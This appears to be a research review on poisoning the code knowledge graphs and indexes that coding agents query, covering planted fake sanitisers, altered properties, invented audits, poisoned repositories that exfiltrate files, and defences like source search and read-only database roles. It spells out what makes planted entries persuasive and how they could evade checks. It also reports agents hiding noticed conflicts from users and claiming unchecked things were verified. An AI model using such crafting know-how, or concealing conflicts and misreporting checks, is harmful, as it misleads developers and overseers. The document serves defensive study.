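Two raters sorted the answers into trusting, sceptical and mixed. Six of the 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were mixed, but the researchers moved them all into the trusting group because each had accepted the sanitiser and added only caveats unrelated to the quality of the data. Without that change, Sonnet's rate of trusting answers is 80%, and the repeat against a live database produced the same split of 24 and six. The change seems fair, since a developer who reads "yes" followed by general recommendations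 will mostly remember the yes.

A rate of 100% is also less serious than it looks. The agent had only the graph to go on, and a well-made false entry looks exactly like a true one, so an agent that rejected this sanitiser would have had to reject a real one too. The main trial therefore measures how readily models accept graph results in general. The experiments that varied the entry, the question or the delivery are better evidence of what makes models believe a planted entry.

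### Names and security references

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues wrote the false sanitiser at four levels of skill and tested three models on each. They also ran a version without a tool, pasting the graph data into the prompt as ordinary text.

| Level | What the planted entry looks like | Accepted through the tool | Accepted as pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A suspicious name, such as hack_sanitize_v2 | 0% for all three | 0% for all three |
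| Basic | A reasonable name with something out of place, such as the wrong file extension | Sonnet 4.6 32%, GPT-5-mini 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 15% | 0% for all three |
| Competent | Correct naming and a reference to OWASP | 100% for all three | Sonnet 4.6 100%, the other two 0% |
| Expert | Also cites a code review, a penetration test, an automated scan and a security audit | 100% for all three | 100% for all three |

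Models do not believe everything a tool returns. A wrong file extension made them doubt the entry most of the time. But the step from basic to competent both removed the odd detail and added the OWASP reference, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

The paper concludes that the attack's success depends on how much effort the attacker puts in. On these figures, little effort is needed, because an insider who has studied the graph's naming conventions is unlikely to give a planted function a suspicious name like hack_sanitize_v2.

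The tool figure for Sonnet 4.6 at the competent level is inconsistent with the scoring the researchers describe. They say the tool figures are strict, counting only clearly trusting answers, but they report 100%, while strict scoring of the main trial gave 80%. Their list of future work still includes testing the lower levels through a tool, which suggests that they added these results late. Using 80% instead would not change the overall pattern, a steep rise between the basic and competent levels.

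### Supporting entries and altered properties

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a competent entry as pasted text, so Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried giving it more support. With the sanitiser alone, the model accepted the claim in none of 30 trials. It accepted the claim in 53% of trials when they added references to a code review and a penetration test, and in 80% when they also added a security audit and an automated scan. The second increase was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, so they call it only suggestive. The expert level in the table used much the same references and was accepted in all 20 trials, which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

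None of those reviews or tests took place. The attacker only has to add one more false record for each reference, but each one also gives a suspicious reader something to check. Gemini accepted the claim every time it came through the tool, even without these references, so corroboration seems to matter mainly when a model might otherwise reject the claim.

GragPoison's supporting relations helped the system retrieve a false claim. Here, the model would receive the claim even without the extra entries, but they make it more convincing.

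Falsifying the properties of a real function worked better than inventing a function. When the text was pasted into the prompt, GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the altered values for ExecuteDatabaseQuery in every valid trial. When the prompt also showed the old values, GPT-5-mini accepted the altered ones in 28 of 29 trials (96.6%), and the other two models still accepted them in every valid trial. Three models were also tested through the tool, and each accepted the altered properties in all ten trials.

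The researchers attribute this success to the node's "legitimate provenance", but that can't explain why the models believed the change. The prompts contained only the function's name and properties, with nothing about where the node came from.

A better explanation may be that the models accepted the property because it directly answered the question. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro always rejected the competent planted chain when it was pasted as text, yet they accepted the pasted properties. A function named ValidateAndSanitizeInput might do its job badly or clean the wrong kind of input, while "parameterized: true" leaves much less room for doubt. The prompt's wording may also have helped, since it asked whether, "based on these properties", someone had dealt with the problem.

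### Claims a model can judge for itself

Three models accepted the insecure coding patterns in at most 20% of trials, which shows that a model can reject an entry when it recognises the content as dangerous.

That resistance may not carry over to writing code. Sun and colleagues found that some agents copied flaws they could usually identify when asked to review their own work.

Outside code graphs, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the plausibility of false information in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models a web search tool and 418 factual questions, and rewrote the search results so that a false answer fitted into the surrounding text. For a question asking for the German chancellor, the plausible false answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor; the implausible one was Teslan Fengrave, an invented person; and the unrelated one was the number 11, the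 correct answer to a different question.

On average, models adopted the plausible answers in 68.0% of cases, the implausible ones in 36.9% and the unrelated ones in 12.6%. So models rarely adopted an answer of the wrong kind, but they often adopted an unfamiliar name in the right place. This is a problem for code graphs, where nearly every name is unfamiliar. A model has no reason to recognize ValidateAndSanitizeInput in a private codebase even if the function is real, so the invented name doesn't make the planted entry less plausible.

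Knowing the right answer only partly protected the models. On questions that a model had answered correctly without a tool, a plausible false result still replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. Models adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly, and facts about software can also change within a month.

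Park and colleagues planted false write-ups about 11 real software vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about the three that were old and well documented. One of those claims was that an invented function, sanitizeArgs(), protected the build server Jenkins. It was almost the same lie as the planted sanitiser, but it failed because the model already knew about the flaw.

Seven of the others came to light after the model's training data ended. The false claims about them concerned runtime behavior, such as the behavior of a request authenticator in Oracle's business software or a hardened parser in Apache Tika, a document-processing tool. Opus 4.6 accepted all seven. The remaining claim was about the database Redis. An earlier model accepted it, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts.

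These results support the idea that models adopt claims they can't check. But Park and colleagues assigned claims to the levels of their Verification Boundary partly by which ones the models adopted, so their finding that models consistently adopt claims at the uncheckable level is partly true by definition. A better test would have other people classify new claims in advance, then see whether the models behaved as predicted.

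### How a false account is told

Park and colleagues also noticed that the more persuasive write-ups were often first-person accounts of working through the problem, with precise but invented measurements. These write-ups offered a complete alternative method, so the agent had less reason to keep looking. They also named the correct approach and explained why it supposedly failed. Above all, they made claims about outside components and running software, which the agent could not easily disprove.

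These observations come from pilot rounds. The researchers did not test otherwise identical write-ups with and without each feature, so we don't know how much each one contributes. The evidence is better for mentioning the truth before rejecting it. KEPo's planted histories did something similar, and in one test they were much less successful without the transitions.

Most of these devices need room for prose, which a retrieval index provides. The closest equivalent in a graph is probably the invented reviews and tests at the expert level, with precise detail that sounds as if somebody did the work.

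### Whether a tool result carries extra weight

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that the tool itself makes false data more credible. Their main evidence comes from GPT-5.1, which accepted the planted sanitiser in none of 30 trials when it was pasted as text, but in all 30 when it came through a tool. The model also accepted the claim every time when the researchers wrote the tool messages by hand, with no working tool. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.6 accepted nearly everything, however it was delivered.

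Their other results show the same pattern in models besides GPT-5.1. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0% with pasted text to 100% through the tool, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 20% to 100%. But the two versions also differed in content. The pasted version was a one-line description of the call chain, followed by a question based on it. The tool version returned structured records and came with an instruction to use the graph. Either the structured format or the instruction could have made the models less cautious.

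The results with pasted text also depended on function names. In a separate set of 20 trials, GPT-5.1 accepted the pasted claim every time when the names began with the clean-up prefix "SecurityTest_V2_" and never when they didn't. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers call the prefix a "minor scepticism cue", but in their figures it made models more likely to accept the claim wherever it had an effect. If an irrelevant label can move a model's acceptance rate from 0% to 100%, the same jump between pasted text and a tool is weaker evidence that models trust tools more.

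To find out what was responsible, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran a more careful experiment on Sonnet 4.6. They varied whether the data came in a tool message or a user message, whether it was plain text or JSON, whether its fields were described, and whether the system prompt was generic or agent-style. This made 16 conditions with ten trials each. Averaging over the last two factors leaves four groups.

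| | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 100% | 100% |
| Tool message | 75% | 100% |

Sonnet accepted the claim in every user-message trial and in an average of 87.5% of tool-message trials. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern. All ten trials in which Sonnet did not accept the claim used plain text in a tool message, and six of them came from a single condition. Perhaps this is because tools usually return data rather than sentences.

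The researchers report that the interaction between message type and format explains 62.9% of the variance. An interaction is the part of the result that the two factors produce only in combination. Their own figures give a much smaller share, and the calculation is short. The 16 condition averages have a mean of 93.75%, and their squared distances from it add up to 3,975. The interaction effect compares the four groups in the table:

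(100 − 75 − 100 + 100) / 4 = 6.25

The interaction between message type and format contributes 16 × 6.25² = 625 to the variance, which is 625 / 3,975 = 15.7% of the total. The printed 62.9% probably comes from dividing by two instead of four when calculating the 6.25. The paper's other two-factor interactions are also four times too large. Message type and format each explain 15.7% too, because all three figures reflect the one low group.

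The choice of model matters more than the correction. Sonnet already accepted almost everything when it was pasted as text, so the experiment could show that a tool message lowers trust but could hardly have shown that it raises trust. Running the same 16 conditions on GPT-5.1 would have addressed whether it does.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested the idea on a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Each trial named an item and asked for its assigned code. The model could answer AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or abstain. The conversation contained a record with the wrong code and no information from which the model could work out the right one.

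In the first study, Opus 5 adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result, but never when it appeared only in an earlier statement attributed to the assistant. In a second run, the counts were seven of 24 and none. This is limited evidence for the authority of tools, because an unsupported remark by the assistant gives the model little reason to adopt the code.

Bronder's third study therefore tested ordinary text more fairly. The user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and asked the model to inspect both. Opus 5 adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it, and in all 60 when the plain text did. This seems to have happened because the user had presented the record as something to consult. The graph question did this too, with an instruction to check the call chain in the graph.

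Bronder tested one model on an artificial task, and the results shifted for no clear reason. The tool-result rate halved between two runs four days apart. In the first study, the model adopted the wrong code in all eight trials when that code was SABLE but in only two of eight when it was AMBER. The choice of word seems to have affected the answer because the model had so little else to go on.

The same study included a tool result with extra fields, one of which marked the record as unchecked. When the record was false, the fields did nothing to stop Opus 5 from adopting the wrong code, which it did in 15 of 24 trials. They did make it more cautious about correct records, lowering its right answers from 11 of 12 trials to three of 12.

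Yang and colleagues presented the same false content to models as a tool result, as information from the user, or under a heading for background context, and found that the effect of the presentation depended on the kind of tool. For summaries written by another model, it made little difference. Adoption of false web search results was also similar, except that it rose under the context heading. Models trusted a false arithmetic result much more when it was presented as a program's output, which makes sense because people run programs to get exact answers. A code graph resembles both the arithmetic program and the text sources, since an exact query returns statements that someone or something else wrote. Nobody has tested which it resembles more.

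### The developer's question

The wording of the question had one of the largest effects in the experiments. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues replaced the yes/no question with "Analyse the security posture of processUserRequest", the trust rate fell from 100% to 3.3% for Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The low rates show that a model commits itself less often when it can choose the form of its answer. This is useful, but it does not mean that the models recognised the entry as false. The researchers explain that the open-ended request produced an analysis instead of a verdict, and that the models hedged. An answer could therefore avoid the trusting category without questioning the data. A developer who reads an analysis that lists input sanitisation among the function's strengths may still leave the flaw unfixed.

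Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues defend the yes/no question as the most common pattern in practice, but they offer no data on what developers ask. A reviewer with one doubt might ask a yes/no question, while someone new to the code might ask for an overview. The abstract reports both sets of results, but quoting only the 100% figure leaves out the condition that produced it.

The kind of work a developer delegates matters too, at least for attacks that run code. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), from 20 real repositories. They hid a command in a project file to send a system file to the attacker's server, and counted the attack as successful if the system file arrived. The main tests comprised 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4, varying the user's task, the style of the request and the extra guidance given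 to the agent.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The highest rate is 5.3 times the lowest, although the paper's abstract gives a difference of up to 4.5 times. Some of the gap exists because an agent fixing a bug may never run the poisoned file. But running tests and installing the project still produce different results when the agent has read the file. In the runs without extra guidance, once Codex had read it, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time during testing and 26.4% during installation. Warnings were less common during testing (11.3%) than during installation (35.7%).

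Zhu and colleagues suggest that the task shapes how an agent interprets what it reads. In one project, Codex inspected a configuration file during installation, noticed a suspicious command and warned the user. When asked to run the tests in the same project, it treated the poisoned test file as a normal part of the test setup and continued. A planted graph entry is a different kind of attack because it contains no command to run, but the task might still matter. An agent asked to audit the graph might question an entry that it would accept if asked only to use the graph. Nobody has tested an audit request on poisoned entries.

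The style of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the attack's success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, and the paper gives two incompatible reasons. One is that a vague request makes the agent explore more and find the poisoned file. The other is that the agent does less work and never reaches the file. This second reason comes from comparing two runs, in which the short request led to 37 tool calls instead of 52. It is more convincing, especially as agents given short requests also completed fewer of their tasks. Hurried, misspelled requests made little difference.

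The program around the model seems to matter as well. With GPT-5.4 and no extra guidance, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of test-running tasks in Codex but only 13.1% in another agent, OpenCode. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had a similarly low rate of 12.2%. But the paper records Claude Code completing none of its 610 tasks in that setting, which suggests a fault in the setup or the scoring. An agent that fails at its tasks may avoid an attack by accident, so these comparisons are weak evidence of which product is safer.

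A trust rate also measures only a model's stated judgment of a claim, which may not match what the model then does. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Belief* (2026), five models rated the credibility of 196 false notices, then received a related request and simulated tools. Some notices imitated familiar scams, and others gave false schedules, places or procedures. The models' actions depended more on whether the action itself looked risky than on how credible they had rated the notice. Four of the five models were more likely to take the harmful action when they weren't asked for a rating first, so asking for one can itself make a model more careful.

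By that reasoning, an agent might act on a planted entry more readily during a coding task, when nobody has asked it whether the entry is true. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked their models for a verdict but did not test what an agent would do next, such as approving a change or leaving a sanitiser out of new code.

### People and newer models

We can't say whether agents are easier to fool than human analysts. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues left that comparison to future work because it would need ethical approval. An engineer who had worked on the search page for years might wonder why they had never heard of ValidateAndSanitizeInput, but a contractor in their first week would have no more reason to doubt it than the agent did.

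The nine models are also no longer the newest, and nobody appears to have repeated the graph trial on later ones. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried to include GPT-5.4 in a survey that used pasted text, but every trial returned an error.

Related tests suggest that newer models still accept much false information. Yang and colleagues ran part of their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each adopted plausible false answers about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, the four models switched to the false answer 33.3% to 40.0% of the time. This is lower than the averages for the 14 mostly smaller models, but the four were tested on only a subset of the questions.

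Upgrading to a newer model may not always help. In a small survey by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues that used pasted text, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 each rejected the planted sanitiser in all five trials, while Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in all five. Five trials per model are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers did not report how the two older versions responded when the text came through a tool.

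## Whether an agent can catch a false entry

Agents tend to accept plausible entries, and the simplest defence would be to tell them to be more suspicious. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report that this had no measurable effect. They tried increasingly stern system prompts, which told the model to verify every tool response independently and to treat all external data as potentially compromised. The models acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning, then accepted the planted data anyway. The researchers give no table or trial counts, so it is hard to know how small an effect they could have detected.

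They conclude that "architectural factors", not written instructions, shape what models trust. But an agent with only the graph tool, as in the main trial, could not verify anything independently, even if it was willing to. In their own experiments, changing the wording from a yes/no question to an open-ended one also made a large difference.

In a broader test by Yang and colleagues, instructing six models to check conflicting tool results by making further calls had a modest effect. Adoption of false search answers fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and adoption of false arithmetic results from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked properly. Instructing the models to compare results with their own stored knowledge lowered adoption of false search answers slightly more, to 67.6%, but accuracy on genuine search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. In the arithmetic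 test, the tool altered every number it printed, so rerunning the calculation could not give the right answer. A model could still do the arithmetic itself, but an agent with only a graph of a private codebase has no comparable way to find the right answer.

Park and colleagues got much better results with security agents that could also read source code. Their prompt told the agent to distinguish between claims it could check against the available files and claims about how outside software behaves when it runs. On five challenges where the agent had always adopted a false claim, the rate fell to zero or nearly zero. The agent marked the claim as unverified and worked from the source code instead.

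Five cases are very few, and in one of them the agent with full tool access had already rejected the claim without this prompt. The researchers also did not report a test on true claims. A true claim about an outside component would presumably get the same "unverified" label, so the agent would also lose some good advice.

### Asking the agent to think again

Another approach is to let the agent answer and then challenge the answer. In a general challenge, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked the model to review its assessment critically and consider whether any of the data could be unreliable. In a specific one, they asked whether an attacker could have injected the ValidateAndSanitizeInput node. Each figure below is the share of about 30 trials in which the model flagged the data.

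| Model | General challenge, poisoned data | General challenge, clean data | Named node, pasted text | Named node, through a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 100% |

The general challenge looks effective until one reads the clean-data column. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 rests on poisoned data, and that GPT-5-mini reviews a million answers. It flags 967 of the 1,000 poisoned ones, but also 966,033 of the 999,000 clean ones. The chance that a flagged answer is poisoned is therefore

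P(poisoned | flag) = (0.967 × 0.001) / (0.967 × 0.001 + 0.967 × 0.999) = 0.001

This is still one in 1,000, as it was before the challenge. The 0.967 cancels out, so a rate of 73.3% or 100% would give the same result. A flag is informative only if the model raises it more often on poisoned data than on clean data.

Thirty trials can't show that the two rates are exactly equal, but a small difference would not make the method useful. Even if the model wrongly flagged only 1% of clean answers, it would produce about ten false alarms for every poisoned answer it caught.

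### Naming the suspected node

With the specific challenge, models caught nearly every false entry when the data came through a tool. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues warn that this may be partly an artefact, because their tool gave the same reply to every query and a model asked to look again might have flagged the data for that reason.

A bigger problem is that they report no matching test on clean data, so the calculation above can't be done. The challenge suggests an attack but gives the model no new evidence, so the model might reject a genuine sanitiser just as readily when asked whether an attacker had planted it.

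The pasted-text results are hard to interpret too. GPT-5-mini flagged the data in 96.7% of trials after the vague challenge but in only 43.3% after the specific one, even though the specific one practically gave away the answer. If both tests used pasted text, as seems likely, they probably counted different things as a catch. The researchers attribute Gemini's low rate to the challenge's inability to undo its trust in a claim it has already accepted. But Gemini may rarely have accepted the claim in the first place. In most of their other pasted-text tests, it accepted an entry of this quality in at most 10% of trials, though in one test the rate was 40%.

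The defender also has to know which function to suspect, and someone who knows that can search the repository for it without asking a model. A program could ask the agent about every function on every path, but the usefulness of the answers would then depend on the false-alarm rate, which is not reported.

### Showing the agent what changed

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also gave agents an earlier snapshot of the graph, in which a query for the sanitiser returned nothing. The agents recognised the node as new and flagged it as suspicious. The paper calls this effective but gives no rates.

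A real fix would look much the same as a false entry. When a team repairs an SQL injection flaw by adding a sanitiser, the graph also gains a node that was missing last month. Unless agents can tell a real fix from a false entry, they are only flagging new code.

Even when the models saw the old and new values of altered properties together, they took the changes for ordinary fixes. An agent can use an earlier snapshot to decide where to look, but it needs other evidence to decide whether a change was legitimate.

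### A source search that finds no such function

In the most promising test, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models both the poisoned graph and a tool for searching the source code, which reported that the sanitiser did not exist in the repository. They ran ten trials per model, but two of GPT-5-mini's failed with errors.

| Model | Accepted the claim | Mixed | Flagged the contradiction | Rejected the claim |
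|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

All three models had accepted the claim every time with the graph alone. With the second tool, their most common response was to point out the discrepancy and recommend an investigation, which is what a developer would want. The researchers did not run the test on clean data, but a search for a genuine function would normally find it, so the agent would have no contradiction to report. False alarms should therefore be much rarer than with the general challenge.

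The paper reports trust of 0% to 25%, but that range excludes Claude's four mixed answers. In the main experiment, the researchers counted a mixed answer as trusting if it accepted the sanitiser and only added caveats. They don't say how many of these four did so. If all four did, Claude's rate would be 40%, the highest of the three. The samples are also small. Zero acceptances in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, though the fall from 100% is still far too large to be chance.

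The description of the experiment does not make clear whether the models chose to search the source or followed an instruction in the prompt. An agent with other work to do may skip that search if it already has a clear answer from the graph.

A search by name also shows only whether a function exists. If the attacker changes "parameterized" to true on ExecuteDatabaseQuery, the search will still find the function, and the agent has to read its code to discover that the property is wrong. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test the second tool against altered properties, although these were among the most convincing false entries in their other experiments.

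An agent may also treat something as checked when it hasn't been. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that did not assess whether the evidence made sense spatially, then declared the timestamps verified and "in full alignment". An agent that finds a function called ValidateAndSanitizeInput could similarly report that the input is clean without reading the function.

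### Why missing work items did not help

In the earlier follow-up, the agent found no mention of the sanitiser in the team's work items and explained this away. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph's authority outweighs a lack of support elsewhere. But the models did change their answers when a search of the source code found nothing. This is probably because a real function is much more likely to be missing from work items than from the source code.

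Suppose, for illustration, that one function in 1,000 in the graph is invented, half of the real functions have no work item, and a source search misses 1% of the real ones. A missing work item then raises the chance that a function is invented from 0.1% to 0.2%, so an agent would be right to give it little weight. An empty source search alone raises it from 0.1% to about 9%.

Even at 9%, most empty searches would have an innocent explanation, such as code generated during the build or a function in a library that the search doesn't cover. The agent still shouldn't tell the developer that the path is safe if it can't find the sanitiser, but it doesn't have to decide whether an attack took place.

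Search results in production will often be less clear than the "not found" in this experiment. A search might return a function with a similar name, or a sanitiser in another service. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list ambiguous contradictions as future work.

### Noticing a conflict and carrying on

An agent that finds contrary evidence may not act on it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention, such as printing messages, while the existing code used another, such as logging. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of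 those 20.

Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence told the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, neither agent rewrote existing code. The sentence named the two sources and specified which to follow, which an order to verify everything does not do. The agents also had to read the code to add the requested feature, so they came across the contradiction without having to look for it.

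A team could write a similar rule for its graph, telling the agent to follow the source code whenever the two disagree. Nobody appears to have tested this on a poisoned graph. Xu and Wu think the model followed the outdated file over the code because the file arrived as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to rank below instructions. Graph entries and source code both arrive as tool output, so even without a rule the agent has less reason to favour the graph.

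An agent may also notice a conflict without telling the user. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models adopted a false arithmetic result. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% to 96.0% of these runs, and the correct value in well over half. Yet across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search or arithmetic result warned the user. Without a warning, a developer who reads only the answer would not know that the agent had noticed a conflict.

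A false entry is easier to catch if acting on it causes an error. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied 732 runs involving outdated instructions from three real open-source projects. One instruction gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs, but they usually found the right folder within a few steps, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run.

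Even this failure was easy to miss. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the old command, the agent's first check of the fix ran no tests, but the shell reported success because the agent had piped the output through another command. None of these agents corrected the instruction file, so the next agent could make the same mistake. A planted sanitiser gives an agent even less to notice, because the program runs exactly as before.

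### When the second source is poisoned too

An attacker who expects the agent to search the source code could add a stub for the false function to the repository. The stub would have to pass code review, but it would be easier to get past a reviewer than a working exploit, since an unused function does no harm by itself. It would fool an agent that only searches for the name, but an agent that opened SearchController.cs would see that processUserRequest never calls it.

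Park and colleagues suggest other attacks that might get around their defences, but they did not test these attacks. An attacker could put false claims in code comments or invented patch notes so that they look like local evidence, or publish several write-ups containing the same false claim. They found that consulting several sources reduced adoption of false claims when correct documents were available, but it can't help when every available document is false.

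More sources can even make matters worse if the agent just counts how many agree. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave small language models the verdicts of four network intrusion detectors and corrupted some of them. With one corrupted detector, the models' accuracy under a plain prompt fell to between 50% and 72%, mostly because they declined to give a verdict. With three, it was at most 8%. When models adopted the corrupted verdict, 95% of their explanations cited the number of detectors that agreed.

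Agreement between sources is weak evidence when they share an origin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes three reports whose agreement added no independent evidence because all three came from the same failed attempt. A code graph and a documentation index would likewise agree if both had drawn on the same false wiki page.

Zhang's remedy was to test each candidate verdict against the raw network data, which the corrupted detectors could not alter. With three detectors corrupted, this raised accuracy to between 84% and 88%. The equivalent for a coding agent is to read the source code instead of querying another index.

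The remedy had two weaknesses. When Zhang introduced errors into the check's reference data, the system inherited them and sometimes overruled four correct detectors. The models also misread the check. In an earlier version of the system, they adopted the corrupted verdict in 307 cases where the check supported the correct one, and 88% of their explanations cited the check as support for the wrong verdict. A fixed rule using the same check did not make this mistake.

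These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so a current coding agent might read the evidence more reliably. Still, a program can check simple facts, such as whether a function exists, without the model interpreting the result. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) goes further by counting an observation as witnessed evidence for a positive finding only if the harness can reproduce it.

### What it costs to check

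Teams use code graphs largely to save work. *Codebase-Memory* reports that its graph cut token use to a tenth and tool calls by a factor of 2.1, compared with exploring the code as text. An agent that opened the source to confirm every node would lose most of that saving.

Checking only when sources disagree takes much less compute. Zhang's system needed a language model for just 0.4% of clean traffic. It needed the model for 54% of cases when one detector was corrupted, and for every case when two or more were, so an attack would also make the system slower and more expensive to run. The system could usually skip the model because it ran a quick comparison with the raw data on every case. A coding tool could similarly confirm that each function on a path exists in the stated file, then have the agent read the code only when the answer concerns security.

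An agent could also avoid repeating checks. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory that stores each claim an agent has verified, along with the specific values and logic in the source that the claim depends on. After an update, the agent needs to recheck only the claims whose evidence changed. If ExecuteDatabaseQuery stayed the same, an earlier finding about how it builds queries would still hold. The evaluation used generated repositories, so the savings on a large, untidy codebase are uncertain.

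### Claims that no source file can settle

*EA-Graph* also calls a claim "unprovable" when the agent can't settle it with the evidence it has, for example because a dependency changed but the agent never received the new version. Many entries in a code graph would be unprovable, including "reviewedBy", unless the agent can check the code-review system and is willing to trust that instead.

Park and colleagues recommend that an agent treat any plan that depends heavily on such a claim as provisional, and look for more evidence or ask a person. For the search page, the agent could report that the graph lists the security team as reviewer but that it found no record of the review. The developer would then know what remains to be checked.

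Giving the same caveat to another agent may help less. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as having low reliability and told the models to take the labels into account, but the models still adopted 70.3% of the false results, compared with 75.4% without labels.

An attacker who knows what an agent can check has good reason to make claims that the agent can't check. The invented penetration test and security audit that supported the false sanitiser are examples, because no file in the repository would show that they never took place.

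## Integrity controls that exist and those that are missing

A control on the graph or index works the same way whichever model reads from it. Several useful controls are already standard practice for databases and builds, so a team could adopt them now. Others, such as signed entries, have only been proposed.

A team first has to know which graphs its agents query. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe a prototype that searches a company's infrastructure for knowledge graphs and scores each one against their five preconditions. They recommend read-only access as the first barrier and say it "eliminates the direct mutation vector". They report no trial of it, but they hardly need one, because no one can plant anything through a read-only connection. Read-only access also raises no false alarms, but teams whose agents have good reasons to write to the graph would need a different design.

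### Read-only access in Neo4j

A team using Neo4j can restrict its agents in two places, the MCP server and the database account behind it.

In read-only mode, Neo4j's server hides the tool that runs write queries. The remaining query tool rejects anything that would change data, and Neo4j says the server makes an extra call to the database to guarantee this. Requests can only narrow the list of tools, so an agent can't restore the write tool by altering its request. Neo4j leaves read-only mode off by default, while the database company Couchbase turns it on. Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode* calls the database's own permissions "the authoritative boundary".

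Couchbase is right about the boundary, because a read-only setting on the server protects only connections that go through that server. Anyone with the database password can connect with another program. The setting can also fail, as it did when certain stored procedures bypassed read-only mode in the Neo4j server. So the database account should be read-only too, as Neo4j advises.

The choice of role for that account matters. Neo4j's *Built-in roles and privileges* lists a reader role, which can only read, and an editor role, which can change data but can't introduce new kinds of node, edge or property. The editor role should be enough for the attacks on the search page, because they only need function nodes, "calls" edges and a property named "parameterized", all of which the graph already has. Roles are also cumulative, so giving the reader role to an account that already has the editor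 role doesn't remove any privileges.

Some teams can't create a read-only account. Neo4j's *User and role management*, from the older version 4.2 manual, states that the Community Edition has no roles and that all its users have implied administrator privileges. Neo4j Partners' *Neo4jRole API Reference* still lists roles as an Enterprise feature in the 2025 and 2026 releases. A team on the Community Edition therefore depends on the MCP server's read-only setting. It could also let agents query a disposable copy of the graph and replace it every night, though a planted entry would still mislead agents until the next replacement.

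### A separate identity for the pipeline, and a log

Even when agents have read-only access, the ingestion pipeline needs write access. It should have its own account, with a password that no developer or agent holds. To plant an entry, an attacker then has to compromise the pipeline, feed it false material or find an administrator's login.

Agents that need to save notes are harder to accommodate. Neo4j access rules can select nodes by a pattern, such as the value of a property, but Neo4j's *Role-based access control* says such rules don't work for write privileges. So a team can't use a property to mark nodes as agent notes and let agents change only those. The simplest solution is probably to keep the notes in a separate graph, because a team can grant write permission for each graph separately.

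Permissions can also drift, for example when an administrator grants write access for an urgent repair and forgets to remove it. Software documented by Neo4j Partners compares each role's actual privileges with a declared list and by default reverts manual changes. The same approach would also suit the graph's contents, but this software checks only who may write, not what they write.

A write log can help find a false entry afterwards. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend recording the time, session and account for every write. They would look for nodes written in an interactive session instead of a batch job, changes to security properties such as "reviewedBy" outside a known repair, and writes at odd hours or by unusual accounts. But a developer might act on a false answer based on the entry before anyone reads the log.

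None of this helps when the pipeline itself carries in the false entry, because the log then shows a routine write.

### Authenticated uploads and pinned sources

A platform that accepts symbol indexes, as Sourcegraph does, should verify who uploads them. Giving each repository's pipeline its own credential would stop a stranger from uploading false definitions and one team's compromised pipeline from replacing another team's index. A compromised pipeline could still upload a false index for its own repository.

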